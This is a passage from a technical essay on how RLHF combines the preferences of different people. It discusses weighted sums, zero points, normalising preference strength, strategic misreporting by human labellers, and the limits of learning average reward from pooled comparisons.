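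But rejecting max-min doesn't compensate the 10%, and how much that matters depends on the stakes. Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society. His objection is weaker for the tone of feedback on a draft, where a user who loses on one prompt may win on the next, than for a response that puts some people in danger.

### The argument from unknown constants

Shirali and colleagues reach weighted sums without assuming anything about rational societies. Their argument, Proposition 3.1, also has three premises:

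1. Comparisons determine each type's rewards only up to a constant, even with unlimited data and a record of each person's type.
2. The rule for combining rewards takes all the types' rewards for a response and returns one number for that response.
3. The result must not depend on the unknown constants.

If the rule is continuous or monotone, it must therefore be affine, meaning a weighted sum of the rewards plus a constant.

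An example shows what goes wrong with other rules. Suppose half of users like detail and have rewards of 5 for a long reply and 2 for a short one. The other half are in a hurry and have rewards of 1 for the long reply and 3 for the short one. If we add 10 to both rewards for the users in a hurry, no comparison between the two replies could reveal the change.

| Rule | Long reply | Short reply | Long reply after adding 10 | Short reply after adding 10 |
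|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 2.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Max-min | 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Nash product | 5 | 6 | 55 | 26 |

Max-min and the Nash product rank the short reply higher before the change and the long reply higher after it. The long reply's average reward is 0.5 higher than the short reply's in both cases.

The general proof is short. Write r(y) for the list of the types' rewards for response y, f for the combining rule and c for any list of constants, one per type. Suppose that adding the constants never changes the gap between two combined scores:

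f(r(y) + c) − f(r(z) + c) = f(r(y)) − f(r(z)).

Setting c = −r(z) turns the left-hand side into f(r(y) − r(z)) − f(0), so the gap depends only on the differences in rewards and can be written as ψ(r(y) − r(z)). The gap between a first response and a third is the gap between the first and the second plus the gap between the second and the third, so ψ(s + t) = ψ(s) + ψ(t) for any two lists of differences s and t. If f is continuous or monotone, ψ must be linear, which makes f a weighted sum plus a constant.

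Shirali and colleagues' proposition, as worded, requires only that the ranking of responses stay the same, but the proof also depends on the gaps between responses staying the same. The ranking condition isn't enough because the cube of the average reward ranks responses just as the average does, whatever the constants are, but is not affine.

The surrounding text supplies the missing condition, which is that the optimal policy must stay the same. Under the KL penalty, that policy depends on the gaps between rewards. For example, if a rule cubes the average reward, two responses with averages of 2 and 1 get scores that differ by 7. Raising every reward by 1 increases the difference to 19 and, at λ = 1, multiplies the odds in favour of the better response by e^12. The argument therefore holds for the penalised objective. If we care only about rankings, it shows that the rule must order responses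 by some weighted sum.

### Supplying a zero point

Max-min and the Nash product fail the test because their results depend on where the zero of each type's reward is set. But a developer can choose that zero, for example by subtracting from each type's reward the average reward that the type gets from the reference policy. Any constant in a type's rewards then cancels, so both rules give stable results.

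This does not contradict the proposition, because the combined score of a response now depends on the types' rewards for other responses, which premise 2 excludes. Shirali and colleagues note in a footnote that the Borda score falls outside their proposition for the same reason. They attribute the Borda score's defects, such as its sensitivity to which responses the dataset compares, to this dependence. This objection is weaker against a baseline taken from the reference policy, because the penalised objective already depends on that policy.

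Other work on alignment simply adopts a baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure each person's welfare relative to a random choice between the two options on offer, and their framework includes protecting the worst-off person as a special case. Aouad and colleagues assume an "outside option" that is worth zero to everyone.

A refusal to answer might serve as the outside option, and the two halves of the table would then describe people with different preferences. If a refusal is worth 0 to the people in a hurry and a long reply is worth 1, they pick the long reply 73% of the time. If a long reply is worth 11, they pick it almost always. Comparisons that include refusals would show which half is right, so data can determine the constants once someone chooses a baseline and asks people about it.

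The choice of baseline is a value judgement, though, and it can decide the outcome. Suppose the reference policy produces the long and short replies equally often, and training changes the probability of the long reply to p. Relative to the reference policy, people who like detail gain 3p − 1.5 and people in a hurry gain 1 − 2p. One of these gains is negative unless p is one half, so max-min leaves the model unchanged, while the average favours more long replies. In effect, each type can veto any change that makes it worse off than it was before preference training, even though nobody designed the reference policy to be a fair starting point.

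Premise 3 also requires that the result not depend on each type's constant, but lets it depend on the units. With the zero points settled and all gains positive, doubling one type's gains doesn't change the Nash product's ranking but can reverse the average's. If Shirali and colleagues had required independence from units instead of constants, they would have excluded the average. They therefore assume the comparability between people that averaging needs.

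### Equal weights

Neither argument determines how much each person should count. An affine rule can give one type all the weight, and it can even give a type negative weight unless we also require that higher rewards never lower the combined score. Shirali and colleagues choose to count everybody equally, so each type's weight is its share of the population. They argue that unequal weights require "strong justifications" and are rare in practice. Equal weighting is a sensible default, but it is a separate judgement that their proof does not support. They acknowledge this, calling the choice of aggregation "a social and policy question" and allowing that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

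Harsanyi's impartial observer counts everybody equally because the observer is equally likely to be anyone. Greaves also points to versions of the aggregation theorem that derive equal weights by adding an anonymity axiom, which requires, roughly, that society's ranking stay the same when two people swap utilities. But swapping Alice's and Bob's utilities is meaningful only if a utility of 3 for Alice is equivalent to a utility of 3 for Bob.

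## Comparing strength of preference between people

Averaging rewards across people requires a common unit. Doubling a person's rewards has the same effect as doubling their weight, so the choice of unit also determines how much each person counts. Developers seldom choose the unit deliberately, because the Bradley-Terry model already supplies one.

### Choice noise as the unit

Because a Bradley-Terry reward difference measures how reliably a person chooses, its unit is the noise in that person's own choices. Suppose for the moment that there is a true common scale, on which type u values a response at v_u(y), and let b_u be the type's choice sharpness. The fitted reward is then b_u · v_u(y), and the average reward is

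sum over types u of w_u · b_u · v_u(y).

Suppose Ana prefers a long reply and Ben a short one, each by 0.5 on the common scale, so the two replies tie on average. If Ana's choice sharpness is 4 and Ben's is 2, Ana picks the long reply 88% of the time and Ben picks the short one 73% of the time. Their fitted reward differences are then 2 and 1, so the long reply has the higher average, by 0.5. Ben's preference is as strong as Ana's but counts half as much because his choices are noisier. Gölz and colleagues avoid this in their model by giving everyone the same choice sharpness, b.

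The unit is also very sensitive to rare slips. Someone who picks their favourite 99% of the time has a fitted reward difference of 4.6, which rises to 6.9 if they pick it 99.9% of the time. That increase of 2.3 is as large as the increase from picking it 50% of the time to picking it 91% of the time. Someone who never slips has no finite best-fitting reward difference. That person's weight in the average depends on the penalty the developer puts on large rewards to keep the fit stable.

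### Does consistency show that someone cares more?

Within one person, more consistent choices often reflect a stronger preference. If Ben wavers about tone but never accepts a wrong dosage, he probably cares more about dosages. People also read more carefully when the outcome matters to them, which gives some reason to extend the inference from one person to several. Scaling rewards by consistency also has a practical advantage, because someone who clicks at random gets fitted rewards close to zero and hardly affects the average, so nobody has to find and remove them.

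However, people differ in noise for many reasons unrelated to how much they care. They may be tired, in a hurry, reading in a second language or new to the task. Someone can also waver because they care a great deal about two things that conflict, such as honesty and kindness. Conversely, a person can reject every reply that contains an exclamation mark but barely mind receiving one. A trained annotator who follows a written guideline will appear to care more than almost any ordinary user.

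Choices also look noisy when the model describes a person's tastes poorly. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate preference to each participant in four datasets, assuming that utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. In choices about kidney allocation and food donations, participants differed mostly in the magnitude of their preferences and much less in the direction. These magnitudes come from a Bradley-Terry fit, so a large one may mean that the participant cares a lot about who gets a kidney, or only that they applied a rule that the chosen features describe well.

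The consistency of a person's choices is reasonable evidence of what matters most to them, but weak evidence of whether they care more than someone else. One response is normalisation, which keeps the comparisons within each person and discards those between people.

### Equal range

Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds the utilities across people. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms for social choice. Arrow required society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly removed the part of this requirement that makes society ignore how strong preferences are. They reasoned that evidence of strength has to come from other options. A user's choice between two replies shows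 which one they prefer, but only their attitude to a third reply can show how strongly they prefer it.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine a social planner and ask for an exchange rate between two people. If Ben's chance of getting his best option instead of his worst rises by one percentage point, how far must Ana's fall to leave the planner indifferent? They assume that the planner respects unanimous preferences, and add three axioms:

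- The rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences (separability).
- It does not change when people merely revise their view of options that everybody regards as equivalent to lotteries over the others (invariance).
- It treats people symmetrically (anonymity).

The rate must then be one for one, which gives relative utilitarianism. Separability rules out giving people extra weight for unusual tastes, and invariance rules out giving them less weight for bad tastes. A developer might want to do either, so the axioms are open to dispute. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, and take no position on how anyone should compare people's preferences.

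A drawback of scaling everyone's rewards to the same range is that a person's influence depends on their most extreme options. Suppose the difference between Ana's rewards for two replies spans her whole range. If the developer adds a third reply that she finds appalling, that difference might shrink to a tenth of what it was, although her view of the first two replies has not changed.

Rescaling each user's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before averaging can let a small group decide the outcome. Suppose 2% of users care only that a reply contains no swearing, so they score every reply 0 or 1. The other 98% give scores near 0 or 1 only to extremely bad or extremely good replies, and score everyday replies between 0.49 and 0.51. If the best everyday reply contains a swear word, the 98% gain at most 0.02 each when it is chosen over an everyday reply without swearing, and the 2% lose 1 each. Averaged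 over all users, the gain is at most 0.0196 and the loss is 0.02, so the reply without swearing gets the higher average reward.

### Equal variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) reject equal range because of such cases. They propose rescaling each person's utilities to have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. They mainly discuss how someone unsure between moral theories should weigh them, but they also intend the method for comparisons between people.

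Their argument starts from a principle of "equal say". Somebody who values all options equally has no influence on the result, so they measure a person's say by how far that person's utilities are from being all equal. With n options, a person's utilities are a point in n-dimensional space. The nearest point with all its coordinates equal is the one where each coordinate is the person's mean, and the distance to it is

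square root of [sum over options y of (v(y) − mean of v)²].

This distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal distances mean equal variances. The result depends on using ordinary straight-line distance; if distance is instead the largest gap in any single coordinate, the same argument leads to equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second argument from voting power, which also supports equal variance in the version they find most natural. They mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, which makes the case for equal say stronger for users than for moral theories.

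Whether users' utilities are scaled to equal range or equal variance can decide which response wins. Suppose 48% of users assign four responses utilities of (1, 0, 0, 0), and the other 52% assign them (0, 1, 1, 0). Both groups already have the same range, so equalising range changes nothing, and the second and third responses tie for the highest average, with 0.52 against 0.48 for the first. The standard deviations are 0.433 and 0.5, so equalising variance multiplies the first group's utilities by 2.31 and the second group's by 2. The first response then has the highest average, with 1.11 against 1.04 for the second and third.

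| Method | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Equal variance | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| Equal variance, after deleting option 3 | 1.02 | 1.10 |

Option 2 wins under equal range and option 1 wins under equal variance. The last row shows a problem with equal variance. Everybody values option 3 exactly as they value option 2, so it could be a paraphrase, yet deleting it changes the winner. A language model can produce endless paraphrases of any response, so calculating the variance requires deciding how much each response counts. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues weight options by how probable they are before any evidence. The closest equivalent here is to weight each response by its probability under the reference policy. Paraphrases then divide the same total probability among themselves, so their number doesn't change the result, but each person's scale depends on what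 the model tended to write before preference training.

A developer must also choose between normalising for each prompt separately and normalising once across all prompts. Normalising per prompt gives a user the same influence over the tone of a birthday message as over advice on chest pain. It can also produce cycles when responses are compared two at a time, because every user with a preference is given the same difference in reward between the two responses, and the average becomes a majority vote. If a third of users rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Normalising across all prompts avoids these cycles and lets each user care more about some prompts than others, but it requires estimating every user's rewards across the full range of prompts.

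Both methods also magnify noise. If a user clicks at random, their fitted rewards are small and reflect no preference, but normalisation enlarges them to the same scale as other users' rewards.

### Asking people directly

People can also report how strongly they prefer an answer. Park and colleagues propose that labellers divide 100% between the candidate answers instead of picking one. A single report of 88% to 12% gives information that would otherwise take dozens of repeated choices to estimate. If these percentages follow the same formula as Bradley-Terry choice probabilities, their log-odds are reward differences, and the weighted geometric mean of everyone's percentages corresponds to the average reward.

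Asking labellers how strongly they prefer a response solves a measurement problem, but it does not supply a common unit. Some people use the ends of any scale freely and others stay near the middle, so one person's 88% may express the same feeling as another's 65%. A developer could rescale each person's reports, but that again means normalising by range or variance. Labellers also know that they are reporting strength, so they can exaggerate it.

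### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. A utilitarian apparently has to sacrifice everyone to it.

The average reward has the same feature if rewards have no upper limit. Suppose one user in 1,000 prefers one response by 10,000 and the other 999 prefer the alternative by 2. The average reward is then about 8 higher for the first response. With λ = 1 and a reference policy that produces both equally often, the trained model produces the first response about 3,000 times as often as the alternative.

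Comparisons cannot reveal a utility monster, meaning a user whose preferences are vastly stronger than everyone else's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a user with a reward difference of 20 between two responses chooses the one they like less about once in 500 million times, so no realistic dataset could distinguish a difference of 20 from one of 10,000. A utility monster in a preference dataset would have to come from the fitting procedure, which can assign very large rewards to any user who never makes such a choice, or from what users report about themselves.

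One reply to Nozick is that utilities are bounded. If they all lie between 0 and 1, as in Gölz and colleagues' model, one user in 1,000 can move the average by at most 0.001. A bound is psychologically plausible, since people have similar brains and nobody enjoys a chatbot reply thousands of times as intensely as everybody else. But it rules out only extreme utility monsters, because a user with 1 at stake still outweighs 99 users with 0.01 at stake each.

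Normalisation also limits the influence of people whose preferences really are stronger. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that someone might grant that a utility monster has stronger preferences and still think it unfair for one individual to have so much sway. The drawback is that normalisation treats greater need as if it were greed. A user with a severe nut allergy has far more at stake in a recipe than one who dislikes the taste, but giving both users' rewards the same range within that prompt gives their preferences equal strength.

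The last reply is to accept Nozick's conclusion. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we cannot imagine a life millions of times as good as ours, so our intuitions about the monster deserve little weight. In cases we can imagine, such as the allergy, most people agree that whoever has more at stake should count for more. This seems ethically right, but applying it requires knowing that the stakes are real. A developer can take an allergy into account as a fact, but a large fitted reward is a much weaker reason to override 999 people.

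### Is there anything to compare?

Some economists deny that such comparisons are factual. Lionel Robbins, in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), argued that neither observation nor introspection can test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. In a later article he retold the story of a Brahmin who, on hearing Bentham's principles, replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins did not agree with the Brahmin, but thought no measurement could refute him. The formal version of the argument is that the unit of each person's utilities is arbitrary. As Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain, the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka therefore has no meaning given their utilities alone.

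Harsanyi argued in his 1955 article that we compare the strength of people's preferences the same way we infer anything else about other minds. If two people are alike in everything we can observe, we have no reason to suppose that one of them feels ten times as strongly as the other. For people who differ, he proposed imagining oneself in the other person's position with the other person's tastes. This gives a common scale only if everyone who does this reaches the same answers, and *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that this assumption "has been much disputed".

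Another answer is to stop claiming that comparisons of preference strength are factual. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible purposes of normalisation: stating how strong people's preferences really are, treating people fairly even though their real strengths differ, and reaching an agreement when there is no fact about strengths. The sceptic's argument counts only against the first. Börgers and Choo's exchange rates are similar, because they can be inferred from a planner's choices without access to anybody's mind.

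There is probably no exact ratio between the strengths of two people's preferences, but rough comparisons are enough for many decisions. We can be confident that a user with a nut allergy has more at stake than one who dislikes nuts without knowing whether the ratio is 50 or 5,000. When the stakes are closer, as they are for most questions of style, the unit used to compare users' preferences is a convention that the developer should state and defend, and small differences in average reward mean little.

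### Why exaggeration pays

Adding up strengths of preference gives people a reason to overstate them. Suppose Carla prefers a long reply by 1 and Dan prefers a short one by 2. The short reply is ahead by 0.5 on average, and at λ = 1, with an even reference policy, the model writes the long reply 38% of the time. Carla can change this by picking the long reply in 99 of 100 comparisons, when honest answers would have given 73. Her fitted difference rises to 4.6, which puts the long reply ahead by 1.3 on average, and the model writes it 79% of the time. The true average reward falls by about 0.2. If Dan does the same, their reported strengths become equal, and the data no longer show how strongly each of them prefers their choice.

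Pooling the data limits what Carla can do, but she still has a motive to answer dishonestly. If everyone answers honestly, the long reply gets 43% of the pooled choices. If Carla always picks it, it gets 56%.

Scaling every user's rewards to the same range stops people from gaining influence by overstating all their preferences, but they can still misreport the values between their highest and lowest. Suppose 55% of users value a blunt, a balanced and an encouraging reply at 1, 0.7 and 0, and the other 45% value them at 0, 0.7 and 1. The balanced reply wins with an average of 0.7. If the 55% instead report a value of 0 for the balanced reply, its average falls to 0.32 and the blunt reply wins with 0.55.

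People have a reason to misreport their preferences only if they care what the finished model does and have some idea how their answers affect it. Activists, companies and users who rate a product they rely on have more reason to misreport than paid contractors rating unfamiliar prompts, who have little.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, formally study labellers who misreport their preferences. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can get a policy they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do. They show that two existing methods are not strategyproof, one that maximises the average reward across labellers and one that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

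Their example for the average has two labellers and two responses. To make the numbers concrete, suppose one labeller values only candour and the other only warmth. Response A scores 1/2 on both, and response B scores 3/4 on candour and 0 on warmth. Honest reports total 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so the model gives A. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes candour, the reported totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B, and the model gives B. Her reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

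They also prove that a single strategic labeller can reduce the true average to almost nothing, however many honest labellers there are. In their construction, the liar claims to care intensely about a feature of her preferred response that nobody, including her, cares about. The honest labellers' preferences are so weak that their combined strength is only about that of the largest report the method allows. If the developer first rescaled everybody's preferences to the same size, this attack would fail against two or more honest labellers. The result is therefore a strong argument against adding up unscaled reports, but it does not show that one liar can ruin every method.

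### What strategyproof methods give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, a strategyproof method, meaning one where no labeller can gain by lying, can guarantee at most 1/k of the best achievable average. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance. According to these results, a strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more options must always follow one fixed voter, always choose from the same two options, or pick at random between rules of those kinds.

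Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all ten share a second choice worth 0.99. The second choice has an average value of 0.99, while any one labeller's favourite has an average of about 0.1. A method that responds only to favourites will not select the second choice, because nobody ranks it first. This is a worst case, and the theorem also assumes that labellers might have any preferences and that no money changes hands. Each known remedy relaxes one of these conditions or accepts some loss in average value.

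Park and colleagues charge each labeller for the harm their report does to the others, using the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction design. In the example of Carla and Dan, this means that neither can gain by lying. Suppose getting the reply they prefer is worth 1 more unit of money to Carla and 2 more to Dan. If Carla exaggerates and wins, she must pay 2, the loss she has imposed on Dan, for a reply worth only 1 more to her. If both are honest, Dan wins and pays 1, which leaves him better off.

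In Park and colleagues' version, labellers report percentages and want the combined percentages to be close to their own. Without charges, a labeller can gain by exaggerating. In one of their examples, the rule takes the lowest percentage that anybody gives each answer and rescales the results to total 100%. A labeller who favours an answer at 60%, when everybody else gives it 20%, can report 87% and move the combined figure from 33% to 60%. With the right charges, honest reporting is always the best strategy, and the combined result is as close as possible to everybody's true opinions.

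In principle this gives up no average reward, because everybody reports honestly and the developer can combine the reports as before. But the guarantee covers only closeness to people's opinions, which is not the same as reward. The labellers also have to pay. Park and colleagues suggest a government could tax them or a company could adjust their pay, while Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. Measuring harm in money also brings back the problem of units, since a rich labeller can pay more than a poor one for an equally strong preference.

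Kleine Buening and colleagues fit a reward function to each labeller's comparisons, as a list of weights on features such as length or warmth. For each feature, they take the median of the labellers' weights instead of the mean. Because the estimates are uncertain, they then choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data.

If three labellers put weights of −1, 2 and 3 on warmth, the median is 2. If the third reported 300 instead, the mean would jump from 1.3 to about 100, but the median would stay at 2. The median would also stay at 2 if the first reported −100. With perfect estimates, nobody gains by lying. With n comparisons per labeller and d features, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to the square root of d/n, provided that the comparisons cover everything a policy might do. The result also assumes that a policy can set each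 feature independently of the others, which is a strong condition for text because a reply cannot be both very short and very thorough.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a bound on the loss in average reward that goes to zero as the numbers of labellers and comparisons increase. However, their proof relies on the median approaching the mean as labellers are added, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. Suppose 60% of labellers put a weight of −0.1 on warmth and 40% put a weight of 1 on it. The mean is 0.34 and the median is −0.1, so the method makes replies as cold as possible even though warm replies would give a higher average reward. Adding more labellers does not fix this, because the median, like a majority vote, ignores how strongly the minority prefers warmth.

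Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that a deployed model always chooses between two given options. One strategyproof method is to settle each choice by a vote that ignores how strongly people prefer an option. Exaggeration then has no effect, and voting against one's own preference can only help the option one likes less. Another method is random dictatorship, in which the developer draws a person at random and the model chooses as that person would. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because a single model that chooses at random in the right proportions can give everyone the same expected utility as the lottery, or nearly the same.

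They show that ordinary pooled training approaches a method of this kind as labellers become perfectly consistent, if the training comparisons match the choices the model will face. Their model reproduces the labellers' choice frequencies on pairs, whereas a policy trained to seek high reward among many possible responses does not. Because the settings differ, this result need not conflict with the finding that existing methods reward lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with pointing out that ranking responses by Borda score can reward misreporting.

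Ignoring strength of preference can lead to much worse outcomes on average. Suppose 90% of people prefer one option by 0.1 and 10% prefer the other by 5. The minority's option is better on average by 0.41, but random dictatorship chooses it only 10% of the time and a majority vote never does, so both do worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss from random dictatorship has no limit, but they found only limited losses in their four datasets, which cover kidney allocation, food donations, moral dilemmas about accidents, and 2,387 people's choices between language-model responses. They attribute this to the lack of small groups with very strong preferences opposed to a nearly indifferent majority. This is encouraging, but they estimated strength from choices, so people who care intensely and answer noisily would have looked nearly indifferent.

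## What pooled preference probabilities reveal about the average

Pooled data may not be enough to recover the average reward, even if a developer has settled everybody's weight and unit and everybody answers honestly. The data reveal only the pooled preference probability for each pair of responses, while the average policy depends on the average reward difference.

Write d_u for the amount by which type u's reward for response y exceeds its reward for response z. The two numbers are

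pooled probability = sum over types u of w_u · σ(d_u)

average difference = sum over types u of w_u · d_u.

Standard training treats the pooled probability as σ of a single reward difference shared by everyone. Shirali and colleagues point out that DPO's derivation leads to the average policy only if the average of σ(d_u) across users is close to σ of the average difference. When people disagree strongly, the two values can differ widely.

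### Why strong preferences barely show

Every unit of a person's reward difference counts the same in the average difference, but not in their chance of picking y, because the logistic function is steep near zero and flat far from it. Raising the difference from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to that chance, but raising it from 4 to 100 adds fewer than 2.

Aouad and colleagues give an example in which this reverses the result. For 70% of users, a response has a reward 1 higher than the alternative's. For the other 30%, its reward is lower by some larger amount, say 4. The average difference is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the alternative has the higher average reward. But the first group picks the response 73% of the time and the second group picks it 2% of the time, so the response wins 51.7% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these choices would score it slightly above the alternative.

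The table shows what happens as the minority's loss grows.

| Loss of the 30% | Average difference | σ(average difference) | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.592 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.548 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.517 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 0.091 | 0.512 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 0.000 | 0.512 |

The pooled probability cannot fall below 0.7 × 0.731, or about 0.512, because the minority cannot pick the response less often than never.

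A flat curve can be useful because it limits how much the people with the most extreme preferences can change the result, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those people could be dangerous. But it limits everyone with a strong preference, whether or not they have a good reason for it.

### How the gap depends on disagreement

Let d̄ be the average difference. For a type whose own difference is close to d̄, a second-order expansion gives

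σ(d_u) ≈ σ(d̄) + σ′(d̄) · (d_u − d̄) + ½ σ″(d̄) · (d_u − d̄)².

Now average over types. The middle term disappears because deviations from the average sum to zero, which leaves the formula that Shirali and colleagues use:

pooled probability ≈ σ(d̄) + ½ σ″(d̄) · Var(d_u).

The second derivative σ″(d̄) has the opposite sign to d̄. Disagreement therefore tends to pull the pooled probability towards one half and make a response's average lead look smaller than it is.

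The absolute value of σ″ never exceeds 0.097, so the gap between the pooled probability and σ(d̄) is less than 0.05 times the variance. If people's reward differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap is at most about 1.2 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 2, it is at most about 19 points.

Ordinary disagreements may be closer to the first case. Aouad and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini play 200 survey respondents and estimate how likely each was to prefer one chatbot response to another. On average, the probabilities for two randomly chosen personas differed by 10 percentage points. If half of a population picks a response 60% of the time and the other half 70%, the pooled probability is 65.0% and σ(d̄) is 65.2%. However, people can disagree sharply on a few prompts even when the average difference is small, and a language model playing 200 people may understate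 how much they differ.

The expansion becomes unreliable when disagreement is large. In the example where 30% lose 4, the variance is 5.25 and the expansion gives 0.529, fairly close to the true 0.517. If half the users were instead at 1.79 and half at −2.79, the average and variance would be the same, so the expansion would again give 0.529, but the true pooled probability would be 0.457, below one half. Which response wins most comparisons therefore depends not only on the average and variance but also on whether the disagreement is lopsided.

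### Two populations with the same data

If the shares in the example change slightly, the average can't be recovered from the pooled probability. Suppose 67.6% of users gain 1 from a response and 32.4% lose 4. The response wins 0.676 × 0.731 + 0.324 × 0.018 = 0.5 of comparisons, and its average difference is about −0.62. If instead 67.6% lose 1 and 32.4% gain 4, the response still wins half of its comparisons, but its average difference is +0.62.

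In both populations, each of these two responses wins a pooled comparison with probability one half. Any method that uses only those comparisons must draw the same conclusion about both populations, so it cannot be right about both. Collecting more comparisons would only confirm that probability. The probability would also be one half if every user were indifferent and the average difference were zero.

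The correct policies for the two populations are quite different. If λ = 1 and the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the average policy gives the response 35% of the time in the first population and 65% in its mirror image. If the dataset recorded who made each comparison, a few repeated choices per person would separate the people who pick the response 73% of the time from those who pick it 2%.

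### What the theorems rule out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any deterministic method for learning a reward function from unlimited pooled comparisons will, for some population, fail to rank responses by average reward. Their proof assumes that people always pick the response with the higher reward. Consider two populations in which everyone has a reward of 0 for response a. In the first, half the people have a reward of 3 for response b and half have −1. In the second, half have 1 and half have −3. Each response wins half of the comparisons in both populations, but b's average reward is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

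This result is not very surprising, because choices without noise contain no information about how strong a preference is. Noise would distinguish these two populations, since under the Bradley-Terry model b would win 61% of comparisons in the first and 39% in the second. But noise doesn't distinguish populations in general. The populations split 67.6% to 32.4% follow the Bradley-Terry model and still produce identical data.

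Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that under the Bradley-Terry model, any method for estimating the average rewards from pooled preference probabilities can have arbitrarily large error, even when those probabilities are known exactly and the population has just two equally common types. They measure error as the squared distance between the method's rewards and the true average, after adding whichever constant makes that distance smallest.

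The proof compares two populations. In the first, everybody's reward for b exceeds their reward for a by log 2, which is 0.69. In the second, the difference is log κ for half the people, where κ can be any large number, and log((κ + 4) / (2κ − 1)) for the other half. In both populations, b wins exactly two thirds of comparisons. With κ = 1,000, the two halves have differences of 6.91 and −0.69, and the average is 3.11. Raising κ increases the average without limit but leaves the pooled probability at two thirds.

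Shirali and colleagues describe this theorem as a generalisation of the one by Siththaranjan and colleagues, but its example does not show that a method must get the ranking wrong, because b has the higher average reward in both populations. The example does show that a method can get the policy wrong, since with λ = 1 and an even reference policy, the average policy produces b 67% of the time in the first population and 96% in the second.

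Shirali and colleagues prove a separate theorem about ranking responses by average reward. They call this ranking learnable if some method can beat guessing for every population, using a number of comparisons that depends only on the average rewards and the required margin over guessing. They show that the ranking is not learnable without information about who made the comparisons. This holds for any continuous model of choice and for two or more responses.

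One of their proofs starts with any population and adds indifferent people until the original members make up a fraction 1/γ of the total. It then multiplies the original members' rewards by γ. The average reward does not change, but as γ grows, nearly all comparisons come from people who choose at random. For example, suppose one user in 1,000 prefers y to z by 500 and nobody else cares. The average difference is 0.5, but y wins only 50.05% of comparisons. If that user preferred z by 500 instead, y would win 49.95%. Telling these cases apart with reasonable confidence takes about four million comparisons of the same pair, and it would take more if the user were rarer and the preference stronger.

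In this example, unlimited data would be enough to identify the right ranking, but not for the populations split 67.6% to 32.4%. The theorem is therefore partly about how much data a method needs. It also covers randomized methods, unlike the theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

Shirali and colleagues also show that M-estimators cannot use pooled data to estimate the variance of people's reward differences, which appears in the expansion above. Such an estimate would let developers correct for at least some of the gap. M-estimators choose the estimate that minimises a sum of losses over the data points, and they include maximum likelihood and most practical training methods. With pooled data, the expected loss depends on the users only through the pooled probabilities, and populations with the same probabilities can have very different variances. In the two populations from Procaccia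 and colleagues, with κ = 1,000, the variances are 0 and 14.4.

### What extra structure can add

These theorems allow people's rewards to take almost any form. Procaccia and colleagues note that their result does not contradict earlier work showing that mixtures of choice models can be identified when there are enough alternatives. Counting unknowns suggests why. With two types of people and m responses, there are 2(m − 1) reward differences and one unknown share, but m(m − 1)/2 pooled probabilities. Two responses give one probability for three unknowns, while five responses give ten probabilities for nine unknowns. Having enough probabilities doesn't guarantee a unique solution, though. Developers also rarely have reason to believe that a population contains exactly two types, and each additional type adds m unknowns.

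One can also assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as length and warmth. Aouad and colleagues cite an economics result that pooled choices then identify people's average weights if the comparisons include arbitrarily small differences in every combination of features. Small differences help because the logistic function is almost a straight line near zero, where σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/4. Averaging a linear function's outputs gives the same result as applying it to the average input, so the pooled probability there is about ½ + d̄/4.

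Suppose a developer could produce a version of the response that differed from the alternative by only a tenth as much. In the population where 67.6% gained 1 and 32.4% lost 4, people would gain 0.1 or lose 0.4, and the new version would win 48.5% of comparisons. In the mirror-image population, it would win 51.5%, so the developer could use the data to tell the two populations apart.

Making the differences between replies small enough is hard with text. One reply can be a tenth as long as another, but it is unclear what it would mean for one to be a tenth as offensive. The stronger people's preferences are, the smaller the differences have to be, and smaller differences take more comparisons to detect.

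### When the majority is right

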